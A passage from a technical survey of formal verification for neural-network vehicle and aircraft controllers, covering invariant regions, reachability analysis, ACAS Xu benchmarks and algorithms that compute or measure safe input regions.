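When Prebet and colleagues replaced the second network's action with an emergency brake, 181 of its crashes in the usual traffic and 40 of those with an emergency stop ahead still happened. According to the proof, braking should have prevented all of them.

The cause was the simulator's Euler method, which advances time in small steps and moves each car at the speed it had when the step began. A braking car therefore travels too far. With steps of h seconds, a car braking from v m/s has a stopping distance about vh/2 metres too long. If the following car starts at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s, ten steps per second make the simulated gap 0.5 m too small, so a car that should stop 0.3 m short hits the car ahead. At a hundred steps per second, the error is 5 cm. With finer steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the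 network had caused remained.

#### Using the proof while driving

The monitor can also check the network while it drives, without any verification beforehand. Prebet and colleagues tested two ways to do this on the first network. One, which they call monitoring, brakes whenever the network chooses a forbidden action. The other, shielding, picks the allowed action that the network ranks highest.

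Shielding and monitoring both prevented every crash in 1,000 runs, in usual traffic and with hard braking ahead. In usual traffic, shielding kept the network's full reward of 17.63, while monitoring lowered it to 16.72. With hard braking ahead, both scored 16.47, compared with 5.44 for the network alone.

These results also depend on the simulator, which sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the limit. The invariant excludes those speeds, so the shield would have switched off in those states. Prebet and colleagues had to relax the shield's speed limits to keep it active.

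### Safe regions for aircraft

The hand-written ACAS Xu properties cover only a few encounters. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues derived regions for every advisory of a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLU units each. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

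The regions are derived from the path of an aircraft that follows an advisory. Under the advisory "climb at least 1,500 ft/min", an aircraft in level flight accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it reaches 25 ft/s, which takes 3.1 seconds, and then climbs steadily. Ten seconds after it starts accelerating, it is 211 ft higher. If the aircraft lose horizontal separation at that moment, the advisory is safe for a level intruder less than 111 ft above the starting height, because the climbing aircraft passes more than 100 ft over it. The path is a parabola followed by a straight line, so the region has a curved edge.

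Requiring an advisory to be safe when followed to the end is too strict, because the system can change its advice every second. Julian and colleagues therefore call an advisory "safeable" if it is safe now or if a stronger or opposite advisory a second later could still prevent a collision. For each advisory, they checked the states in which it is not safeable but some other advisory is. The check leaves out states in which no advisory can help, for the same reason as in the highway study.

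Reluplex can only handle straight edges, so they replaced the curves with line segments that enclosed the unsafe side. They also divided the aircraft's climb rates into 100 narrow bands and cut the regions into thin slices of time. This gave 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine threads. Reluplex returned SAT for 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In a separate test, coarse and fine line segments gave the same number of counterexamples, so the approximation probably did not cause them.

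Some of the failures come from the requirement itself. The region where the network must not advise a climb touches the region where it must not advise a descent at one point, and no other advisory is safeable around that point. The network would have to switch between climb and descent advisories exactly there, and a trained network will almost always switch slightly off the point. The cruise-control properties with no tolerance had the same problem at their shared boundary.

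Julian and colleagues propose to check only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves the network some room to switch between them. But a wrong answer does the most harm in states with only one safeable advisory, so a proof that leaves those states out would also have to show that the aircraft never enters them.

Teuber and colleagues later used Mosaic to check eight networks of the same size, one for each possible previous advisory except "clear of conflict". They used an existing proof about collision avoidance and assumed that the intruder was in level flight. Under that assumption, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, the network reversed a climb into a descent and caused a near collision six seconds later. A less thorough search with climbing and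 descending intruders found counterexamples for the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks as well.

"Safe" has a narrow meaning here because Teuber and colleagues ignored cases in which the network's output was "clear of conflict". A network could therefore pass their check and still give no warning when one is needed. In Julian and colleagues' results, that output accounted for 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples.

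### Limits of a derived region

A guarantee for unlimited time holds only for the vehicle in the model. The highway proof assumes exact positions and speeds, a straight lane, a maximum delay between decisions and a minimum braking strength. If a wet road reduces braking below that minimum, neither the invariant nor the proof applies. The aircraft regions assume that pilots respond without delay, an assumption Julian and colleagues planned to change. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) computed all the ways an encounter could unfold within given limits on how the aircraft move, and found that looser limits can lead to unsafe encounters.

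Somebody also has to connect the proof about the vehicle to the proof about the network. Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber and colleagues did this by hand, so no program checked that both proofs used the same condition. Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, generates the verifier's queries and the theorem prover's assumptions from a single specification.

More cautious assumptions make the guarantee apply to more vehicles but shrink the region. In the example with cars at 30 and 20 m/s, the region starts at 55 m if the controlled car can brake at 5 m/s². Assuming only 4 m/s² moves the start to 77.5 m. A proof on the smaller region doesn't cover a car at 65 m, even though a car that brakes at 5 m/s² could still stop in time from there.

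An invariant can also leave out harmless states. The cruise-control invariant squares the relative speed, so it requires the same gap whether the car ahead is pulling away or getting closer. With B = 100, it excludes a gap of 5 when the car ahead is pulling away at 50.

In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) compute invariant sets for cruise control and lane keeping, then check that one step of the controller keeps the vehicle's state inside them. Their earlier work used simpler sets, which take less computation but cover fewer driving conditions. Here they use the largest sets they could compute for their model. Even the largest set usually covers only part of the conditions in which the system should operate, because brakes and steering have limits.

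States outside the region can matter a great deal. If another driver cuts in 40 m ahead at 20 m/s while the controlled car is travelling at 30 m/s, the car is outside the region, and the derived property no longer requires it to brake. If the other driver then brakes hard, a crash may be unavoidable, but braking would still reduce the impact and might prevent the crash. For such states the user needs a separate property, for example that the network always brakes when the cars are closer than the invariant allows.

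## Starting regions for whole trajectories

An invariant covers a trip of any length, but someone has to find it first. The alternative is to follow the vehicle for a fixed time, using a set of starting states as the input region. The verifier then computes where the vehicle can be after each decision.

### Right decisions that end in a crash

The braking controller from earlier brakes everywhere in Box A, which covers closing speeds from 5 to 10 m/s and gaps from 0 to 8 m. A car that starts at 10 m/s with a gap of 8 m needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the car ahead at about 4.5 m/s even though the controller correctly brakes the whole way.

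A car can also leave the box. Suppose the controller decides every half second and the car starts with a closing speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 8 m. It brakes, and half a second later the closing speed is 2.5 m/s and the gap is 6.1 m. That speed is below Box A's range, so the proof no longer applies. The controller stops braking at this point. It brakes again later and the car stops 1.75 m short, but the proof for Box A did not guarantee that.

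### Enclosing the reachable states

The usual method is forward reachability, which *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) defines step by step. Let X₀ be the starting region, and let next(X) be the set of all states the vehicle can reach from X in one time step, given the network's output and any disturbance. Then X₁ = next(X₀), X₂ = next(X₁) and so on. The vehicle is safe up to step T if none of the sets X₀ to X_T contains an unsafe state.

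Computing the exact set of reachable states is intractable for most nonlinear systems, so a tool computes an enclosure, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the tool has proved safety. If one does, the vehicle may still be unable to reach any unsafe state, so the result is "unknown" unless the tool finds an actual trajectory that reaches one.

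Each enclosure is the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose each step turns a square set of states by 45 degrees without changing its size. A tool that stores only upright boxes must enclose the turned square in a box with twice its area. The next step turns that larger box and doubles the area again, so after ten steps the enclosure has 1,024 times the area of the true set. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) mentions this wrapping effect as a weakness of symbolic methods. One tool in that report, GoTube, avoids it, but its guarantees hold only with a chosen statistical confidence.

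Other tools use shapes that can tilt or bend, or they split the starting region and follow each piece separately. Akinwande and colleagues can also bound several steps in one optimisation problem, which keeps the links between variables that a box would lose. This makes the enclosures tighter, but the problem grows with each step included.

### The cruise-control benchmark

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify controlled systems, and one of its categories covers neural network controllers. Its cruise-control benchmark, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it, starts from this region:

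| | Lead car | Own car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The lead car then brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². A network with five layers of 20 units controls the car behind it and makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. For 5 seconds, or 50 decisions, the gap between the cars must stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds times the rear car's speed.

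The smallest starting gap is 90 − 11 = 79 m. The largest required gap at the start is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.3 m, so even the worst starting state has almost 27 m to spare.

That makes the property easy to satisfy. In the model, a car's actual acceleration a approaches the commanded value c according to a′ = −2a + 2c, apart from a small term for air drag. Without drag, the lead car slows from 32 to 23 m/s in 5 seconds and covers 139.5 m. If the network's car held 30.2 m/s throughout, it would cover 151 m and still have a gap of 67.5 m, about 15 m more than it needs. It would break the requirement less than two seconds later. To fail within the 5 seconds, the network would have to command an acceleration of about 0.9 m/s² throughout. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, but the proof is not evidence that the network brakes.

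The speed bands are only 0.2 m/s wide, whereas Demarchi and colleagues' single-decision region for cruise control allowed any speed from 0 to 50 m/s. The bands are probably this narrow because uncertainty about speed turns into uncertainty about position. Two bands of 0.2 m/s let the relative speed vary by 0.4 m/s, which adds 2 m to the range of possible gaps over 5 seconds if the network doesn't react. Bands of 5 m/s would add 50 m. The tool also has to bound the network's response over this growing set of states 50 times in a row. The lead car's position can have a 20 m band because a difference in position alone doesn't grow with time.

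### How large a starting region can be

The other benchmarks show where the tools reach their limits. In several cases, a tool succeeded only after its developers had divided or shrunk the starting region:

| Benchmark | Full starting region | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | Three positions and three speeds, each ±0.4 | CORA: proved in 33 s. CROWN-Reach: proved in 58 min, in 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach: proved only for ±0.004 |
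| Balancing a pole on a cart | Position and angle ±0.1, their rates of change ±0.05 | CORA: proved with each range cut to 40% |
| Spacecraft docking | Two positions from 70 to 106, two speeds ±0.28 | No proof for the full region. JuliaReach: proved with the speed ranges halved |

These reductions multiply across dimensions, so cutting each of four ranges to 40% leaves only 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach's quadrotor region has one trillionth of the volume of the full region. The pole controller makes 500 decisions in 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent decisions make the enclosures too loose for most tools. They attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its curved safety condition.

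How a network was trained can affect verification time as much as the size of the starting region does. In one navigation task, a robot starts anywhere in a square 0.2 units wide and has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained on single points, the ordinary method, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

All these networks are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The verdicts have barely changed since the previous competition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). That year, the tool NNV split the starting region for a pendulum into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the same property in 0.6 seconds.

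Of that year's five tools, only immrax reported that the pendulum property was false. It modeled the network as reacting continuously, while the others modeled it as acting only every 0.05 seconds. The network and the starting region were the same, so comparing the verdicts also requires comparing the timing assumptions.

An aircraft benchmark in the same competition uses a small network system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the own aircraft, which is descending at one of four rates, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. Their height difference must stay above 100 ft for the first ten seconds. When the own aircraft descends at 19.5 ft/s, this requirement is met even if the pilot always picks the worst acceleration that the advice allows. At 22.5 ft/s it is met only if the pilot picks the middle allowed acceleration, and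 at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s it fails with either choice. A failure isn't a collision, because the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation.

### Ten flight paths for ACAS Xu

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) defines ten flight-path properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The intruder flies straight and both aircraft stay at the same height, so only five of the 45 networks are used, one for each previous advisory. The aircraft must never come within 500 ft of each other.

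The researchers set up each case so that the two aircraft would collide if neither turned. They chose the intruder's direction, distance and speed and the time to collision, then solved for the ownship's speed and the relative heading. They sampled directions and speeds to spread the cases out. In all but one case the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules normally put opposing traffic at different heights.

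| Case | Direction of intruder | Distance (ft) | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 |
| 2 | Behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 |
| 3 | 135° right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 135° left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 |
| 5 | 45° left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 |
| 6 | 90° right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 |
| 7 | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 |
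| 8 | 45° right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 |
| 9 | Ahead, same direction | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 |
| 10 | Ahead, oncoming | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

In the starting region, the own aircraft's position can vary by up to 5,000 ft to either side and up to 200 ft forwards or backwards. Speeds and headings are fixed, so each region covers only a small part of the possible encounters, like the region for property 4, which concerns a single decision.

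When a set of states straddles the boundary between two advisories, the tool has to follow both. If it combined every set with every possible advisory, the number of sets could reach 781,250 after ten steps. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reduce the number to 512, if two advisories are possible each time, by recording which advisory belongs to each set. The tools NNV and nnenum both proved all ten properties. NNV took about 39 hours per property on average and nnenum took less than three minutes, mainly because nnenum splits sets only when necessary and handles the aircraft's motion more efficiently.

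Most of a region can be harmless even without the networks. In the head-on case, if neither aircraft turned, they would come within 500 ft of each other only from starting points where the own aircraft was less than 500 ft to either side of the intruder's line. Those points make up a tenth of the region. For the rest, the proof shows only that the networks don't turn a safe pass into a collision. Case 3 seems to contain a mistake, because the researchers' formula gives the own aircraft a speed of about 116 ft/s, not the published 100 ft/s. With the published figures, aircraft starting at the centre of the region would pass about 4,500 ft apart if neither turned.

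### Searching backwards from a collision

The same five networks do cause collisions from other starting states. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found them by starting from the collisions and working backwards. They divided all states in which the aircraft are at the same height and within 500 ft of each other into 1.27 million cells, then treated each cell as follows:

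1. Compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn that led into the cell.
2. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the states in which a network would have ordered that turn.
3. Repeat until no states are left, which rules out the cell, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is outside the system's range and gives a complete path to a collision.

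The second step would normally need a verifier. Bak and Tran instead round each state to a grid before the network receives it. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so they can run the network on each one, whatever the network's size or design. A proof then applies only to the system with rounding. They replay each counterexample on the original networks, and if it doesn't lead to a collision there, they refine the grid and search again.

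They found real collisions in the original networks, usually in less than a minute. In one, an intruder at 1,113 ft/s approaches the own aircraft, which is flying at 140 ft/s. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a second, more worrying case, the own aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder is directly behind and has hardly moved, but the network's input for its direction jumps from −π to π, one end of its range to the other.

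These networks had satisfied most of the single-decision properties that Katz and colleagues tested on them. The first two flights are consistent with those results because neither enters the region of any property that applies to its networks. Properties 1 to 4 cover only own speeds of at least 980 ft/s, property 5 covers only slow intruders, and property 6 covers only intruders flying in almost exactly the opposite direction.

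The model makes the system's task easy because the intruder never turns, the sensors are perfect and the own aircraft follows every advisory immediately. A collision under these conditions is therefore strong evidence against the networks, while a proof that no collision occurs would be weaker evidence for them.

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounding is safe for every such encounter. They also found a flight of the original system at 964 ft/s, just below that range, that ends with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart, inside the 500 ft limit.

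Random simulation also finds some collisions, but not the ones at unusual speeds. Each set of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same height and 0.07 when they were at different heights. In 150 million runs of each kind, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 453 ft/s.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, propose eight starting regions of increasing size for testing other tools. The aircraft start at least 60,760 ft apart, just outside the system's range. The smallest regions let only one or two quantities vary, such as the intruder's position or heading, while the largest, T8, also frees both speeds. The collision rates come from a million simulations per region:

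| Region | What varies | Collisions, same height | Collisions, different heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Intruder's position | 0.2333% | 0 |
| T4 | Intruder's position and heading | 0.0687% | 0.0003% |
| T5 | Intruder's position and speed | 0.0258% | 0.0005% |
| T8 | Position, heading and both speeds | 0.0008% | 0 |

The rate is lower in T8 partly because the smaller regions in the table fix the own aircraft at a low speed, where collisions are more common. If the intruder keeps turning instead of flying straight, the rate for T8 at equal height rises at least fiftyfold.

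T8 contains collisions at equal height, so no tool could prove it safe, even one capable of the full verification that Sheikhi and Bak believe is out of reach of current tools. T8 also includes every starting state in T4 and T5, so it contains collisions at different heights too, even though a million simulations found none.

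## Computing regions instead of writing them

In the work described so far, people supplied the region by describing a situation, deriving conditions from a vehicle model or picking a set of starting states. An algorithm can also compute a region from a sample point, labelled data or the network itself. This takes less judgement beforehand and can find regions that nobody would have written down, but someone still has to decide afterwards whether the network's behaviour in the computed region is correct.

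### Growing a box around a point

The simplest method is to enlarge a box around one input until the network's advice changes somewhere inside it, as in the robustness tests by Katz and colleagues. They call a network δ-locally robust at a point x if its advice stays the same throughout the box of radius δ around x.

For example, at point 4 of their five, the advice stayed the same for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. Bisection would next try δ = 0.0375, and five queries would narrow the gap from 0.025 to less than 0.001. Ehlers used the same procedure for pairs of vehicles.

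The correct advice has to change somewhere. Even a perfect network has only a small robust box around a point close to such a change, so a small box isn't necessarily a fault. Katz and colleagues therefore expect users to set an acceptable δ for each point separately. The method takes the network's own advice at x as the standard, so if that advice is wrong, a large box means that the network gives the same wrong advice over a large region.

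When a box grows equally in every direction, a single nearby violation also stops its growth in all of them. The braking controller brakes fully at a closing speed c of 10 m/s and a gap d of 8 m. If a box around this point extends r units each way, c − 0.5d at its worst corner is 6 − 1.5r, which falls to 1 at r ≈ 3.3. The largest box therefore reaches a gap of only 11.3 m, although the controller brakes at gaps of up to 18 m at that speed.

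### Moving the centre

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets larger regions by moving the centre. It replaces the series of yes-or-no queries with one optimisation problem that finds the violating input closest to the centre. The distance to that input is the radius, and every point closer to the centre satisfies the property. The encoding uses a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU unit, as the encoding for the highway motion predictor does.

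The first version of the method, LEVIS-α, then looks for violating inputs in other directions, opposite or at right angles to the earlier ones. It moves the centre to the average of these violating inputs and repeats until the radius stops changing. Suppose a network has one input, a property holds when that input is between 0 and 10, and the search starts at 2. The nearest violation is at 0, so the first radius is 2. The nearest violation in the opposite direction is at 10, so the centre moves to 5 and the new radius is 5, which covers the whole range.

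In several dimensions, the final ball usually covers only part of the safe region. Chehade and colleagues prove that if the safe region is bounded, the ball touches its edge at two nearly opposite points. They tested the method on a three-input network that computes power flows in a small electricity grid. The final radius was three to nine times as large as those from two simpler methods, one of which kept the centre fixed.

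LEVIS-β collects many balls instead of one. It picks a point just inside the surface of the current ball, where the property must hold, and searches for the next ball from there. The balls can follow a region of any shape, but they get smaller towards the region's edge. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, most radii were below 0.07. That network has 784 inputs, so any practical number of balls that small is unlikely to cover much of the input space.

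The larger networks also needed a faster solver, which removes most of the 0-or-1 variables. It cut the time per problem on the digit network from 10.5 to 1.3 seconds. But it is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only if the ReLU units keep the states that its first stage found. Otherwise a closer violation may exist, which would make the reported ball too large. The errors in the tests were small, at most 0.004, but a user who needs a proof should run a complete verifier on the final ball.

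### Clusters of labelled examples

A box around one point comes with no reason to expect a single answer throughout it. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, take that reason from data. If many examples lie close together and all have the same correct label, the points between them probably have that label too. The method has four steps:

1. Group the examples with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Here k is the number of labels.
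2. Split any cluster that contains more than one label in the same way, until every cluster has a single label.
3. Shrink each cluster's radius from the largest distance to its centre to the average distance. Then rank the clusters by density, the number of examples divided by this radius.
4. For each wrong label, ask a verifier for a point within that radius where the wrong label scores at least as well as the right one.

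They applied this to one ACAS Xu network with about 2.7 million labelled inputs. Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one example, and Reluplex had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest. The reported outcomes cover 36 of them:

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Right advisory proved best against all four others | 18 |
| Proved against some, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on all | 3 |
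| Counterexample found | 6 |

The networks' developers then proposed a stricter test for the six failures, in which a counterexample should have the same relative heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Gopinath and colleagues searched two slices of each cluster, one with the values at its centre and one with the most common values. They found violations in four of the clusters and none in the other two. The experts accepted the violations as real errors but considered them minor cases near the border between two advisories.

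The 18 proofs cover less than they appear to. The clustering used ordinary straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't express, so the queries instead limited the sum of the absolute differences across the inputs. The points within this limit all lie inside the sphere of the same radius, so any counterexample is in the cluster. But they fill only about 5% of the sphere's volume in five dimensions, so a proof leaves most of it unchecked. The 40 clusters are also the densest of 7,100, where the network had the most data to learn from.

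Clustering can also hide errors. If the examples miss a place where the correct label changes, the cluster and the network can both give the same wrong label there, and the verifier returns UNSAT. When no training data are available, Gopinath and colleagues suggest labelling random inputs with the network itself, but those labels are not an independent standard unless someone checks them.

### Reading regions off the network

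*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) derives input regions from the states of the network's ReLU units. A pattern requires some units to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. If every input that matches a pattern gets the same output, the pattern describes a region on which the network's behaviour is known.

The example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes. Its first hidden unit is active when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and its second is inactive when x₁ + x₂ is zero or negative. Whenever both conditions hold, the later layers produce class 1. The region is therefore a wedge with two straight edges, and it is computed from the network rather than guessed.

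Two methods find patterns of unit states that guarantee a particular output. The first records the state of every unit for a single input. It then frees units to take any state, working backwards from the last layer, and a verifier checks each time whether the states that remain fixed still guarantee the output. The second runs the network on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from the unit states in one layer. Each branch of the tree is a candidate pattern for the verifier to check. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method fixes more units and tries again.

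The decision trees found 25 patterns in an ACAS Xu network. One fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs, or 28%. The verifier needed two rounds of additional constraints to prove a property based on this pattern, so the proof may cover fewer inputs than the pattern matched. Gopinath and colleagues also proved 3,600 narrower properties, each of which gives a polytope in the input space. Each proof took about a minute.

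A polytope in five dimensions is hard for people to judge, so they fitted a box inside each one with linear programming. One box covers these encounters, for which the network always reports "clear of conflict":

- distance from 31,900 to 37,976 ft
- direction from 1.684 to 2.5133 radians, which is to the left and slightly or well behind
- relative heading exactly −2.83 radians, nearly the opposite direction
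- own speed from 414.3 to 506.86 ft/s
- intruder speed exactly 300 ft/s

The aircraft have already passed each other, so the advice makes sense. But two of the five inputs are fixed, so the box is a slice with no volume, like the region of property 4. Another published box gives its direction as at least −0.314 and at most −3.14. Those bounds are in the wrong order, so copying them into a query would give a vacuous UNSAT.

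Patterns can also help verify regions that people wrote. To prove that a region leads to a certain output, the verifier can show that every input in the region matches a pattern, and that every input matching the pattern gives that output. For the region of property 10, this took 7 minutes instead of 31. For the region of property 6, a direct attempt timed out after 12 hours. Using patterns to split the work into parallel jobs settled it, and the longest job took just over two hours.

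### Patterns with as few units as possible

The fewer units a pattern fixes, the more inputs it can cover. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with the states that nearly all examples of a class share. Its basic algorithm frees one unit at a time and runs a verifier, then fixes the unit again if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. At the end, freeing any unit that is still fixed would break the proof, except that units kept because of a timeout may not be needed.

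They compared several kinds of region on a map of head-on encounters in which an ACAS Xu network advises a weak left turn. The percentages give the share of that area each one covers:

| Region | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| Pattern learned from the whole area | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary units freed | 32.43% |

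The best pattern covers almost eight times as much of the area as the boxes but still misses two thirds of it. In a handwriting network, freeing units reduced the pattern for the digit 0 from 751 units to 480 and raised its coverage of new test images from 71.51% to 98.78%. Boxes of radius 0.2 around reference images covered none of the test images.

The basic algorithm called the verifier 751 times for that digit. A randomised version, which frees many units at once, needed 33 calls and reached 93.01% coverage. Geng and colleagues also accept patterns that they can prove only within a box around a reference point. An image can match such a pattern but lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply, so the coverage figures may exceed the share of images with a guarantee.

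### What the network does and what it should do

A region computed from the network describes how the network behaves, and its errors have patterns too. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their digit network classified as a 2. From the image's pattern, they computed a box of images that the network misclassifies in the same way. They propose using such boxes for debugging, but a proof for a wrong label looks the same as a proof for a correct one.

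The braking controller has only one ReLU unit, so it has two patterns. When the unit is inactive, the car never brakes, and a verifier can prove this for every closing speed c and gap d with c ≤ 0.5d. This region includes a slow car 100 m from the next one, which shouldn't brake, and a car closing at 25 m/s from 60 m away, which should. Both cars fall under the same pattern because the controller treats them the same.

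Geng and colleagues reply that people use machine learning for tasks where they can't write down the correct behaviour. If nobody can define a handwritten 0, a region that contains nearly all known examples of one may be the best available specification. For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues had domain experts examine some of the computed properties. In one, the network outputs "clear of conflict" at any combination of the two aircraft's speeds when the intruder is 48,608 ft directly behind and flying in almost the opposite direction. The experts confirmed that this property was correct and new to them.

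That review supplies the missing judgement, but only for the properties the experts examined, and 3,600 polytopes are too many to check by hand. Because the algorithm keeps a region only if the property holds there, the verdict is known in advance, and the useful information is the region's location and size. An expert may notice that the region includes encounters that need a turn, or that it leaves out encounters that clearly don't need one. Comparing the regions with the original lookup table could automate part of this check.

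### How much of a region fails

When the property and its region already exist, an algorithm can divide the region into parts where the property holds and parts where it fails. For the braking controller on Box B, with speeds c from 25 to 30 m/s and gaps d from 50 to 60 m, the verdict was SAT, which means the box contains at least one violation. The controller brakes too weakly wherever d > 2c − 2. Below 26 m/s, this includes every gap in the box. From 26 to 30 m/s, the range of failing gaps shrinks steadily from 10 m to 2 m. These two parts have areas of 10 and 24, so the property fails on 34 out of 50, or 68% of the box.

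A program can find this figure without a formula. It bounds c − 0.5d on a box, sets the box aside if the property holds or fails throughout, and otherwise halves both ranges to get four smaller boxes:

| Rounds of halving | Fails throughout | Holds throughout | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 18.8% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 29.3% | 5.0% |

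After five rounds, the failing share must lie between 65.7% and 70.7%. For a real network, computing the exact share is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula, which is thought to be harder than finding one. Practical methods therefore compute an estimate or bounds.

### An estimate from samples

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues replace the bounds with random samples. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, runs the network on 3,500 random points in a box. It lists the box as safe if all the points satisfy the property and as unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise, it halves the box along one input and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

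Marzari and colleagues state with at least 99.9% confidence that no more than 0.5% of any box listed as safe violates the property. If more than 0.5% of a box violated it, a random point would satisfy the property with probability below 0.995, and all 3,500 points would do so with probability below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even over 10,000 boxes, the chance of listing at least one such box as safe stays below 0.03%.

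One test of ε-ProVe used property 2 of ACAS Xu, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option for a distant, slow intruder. For the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and 0 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, covering 97.47% of the region. A separate test with a million random points estimated that 99.25% of the region is safe. The verdict is SAT for both this network and the braking controller on Box B, but less than 1% of the region fails for this network, compared with 68% for the controller.

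Exact results were available for two smaller networks. For one of them, exact counting took almost four hours and showed that 79.1% of the region was safe, while ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and estimated 78.5%. The estimate is usually too low because the algorithm discards the smallest mixed boxes.

However, ε-ProVe can miss very small violations. In Ehlers's study, ten billion random samples per box found none of the violations in eight boxes, and ε-ProVe would almost certainly list those boxes as safe. That result would be correct as stated, because far less than 0.5% of each box fails, but "safe" would not mean free of violations.

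### Bounds that are certain

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, an algorithm that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a network satisfies a property. PV works much like the halving of Box B, but it uses a verifier's bounds on the network's output and adds up probabilities instead of areas. It adds a box's probability to the lower bound if the whole box satisfies the property, and subtracts it from the upper bound if the whole box violates the property. It splits the undecided boxes with the highest probability first, because settling those improves the bounds most.

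On an earlier ACAS Xu case study about the probability that the advice stays the same, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an older tool, SpaceScanner. Boetius and colleagues report that PV also compares well with ε-ProVe, even though ε-ProVe gives only a statistical guarantee. They don't account for rounding errors in the probabilities. PV can also run forever if the probability equals the limit the user wants to prove, because the bounds then keep approaching the limit without proving or disproving the claim.

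All these methods assume that the pieces cover the region without gaps or overlaps. A gap would leave out part of the region, and an overlap would count part of it twice. Davis and colleagues checked this assumption for VERAPAK, their tool that divides a region around each counterexample. They modelled its splitting routine in Dafny, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the pieces fill the original box exactly, that no two share any volume and that the splitting eventually ends.

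The proof that VERAPAK terminates relies on the limited precision of computer numbers. A range of width 1 can be halved 149 times before it reaches the smallest difference the number format can represent, so five inputs allow 745 levels of splitting. That rules out an endless loop, but any real run would reach its time limit long before then. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the tool uses rounded numbers, so Davis and colleagues added automated tests to compare the two. VERAPAK can label a box "unsafe" because of a single violation, so the total volume of its unsafe boxes can overstate how much of the region fails. For example, if it labeled the whole of Box B unsafe, the volume would suggest that 100% of the box fails instead of 68%.

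### Volume and real traffic

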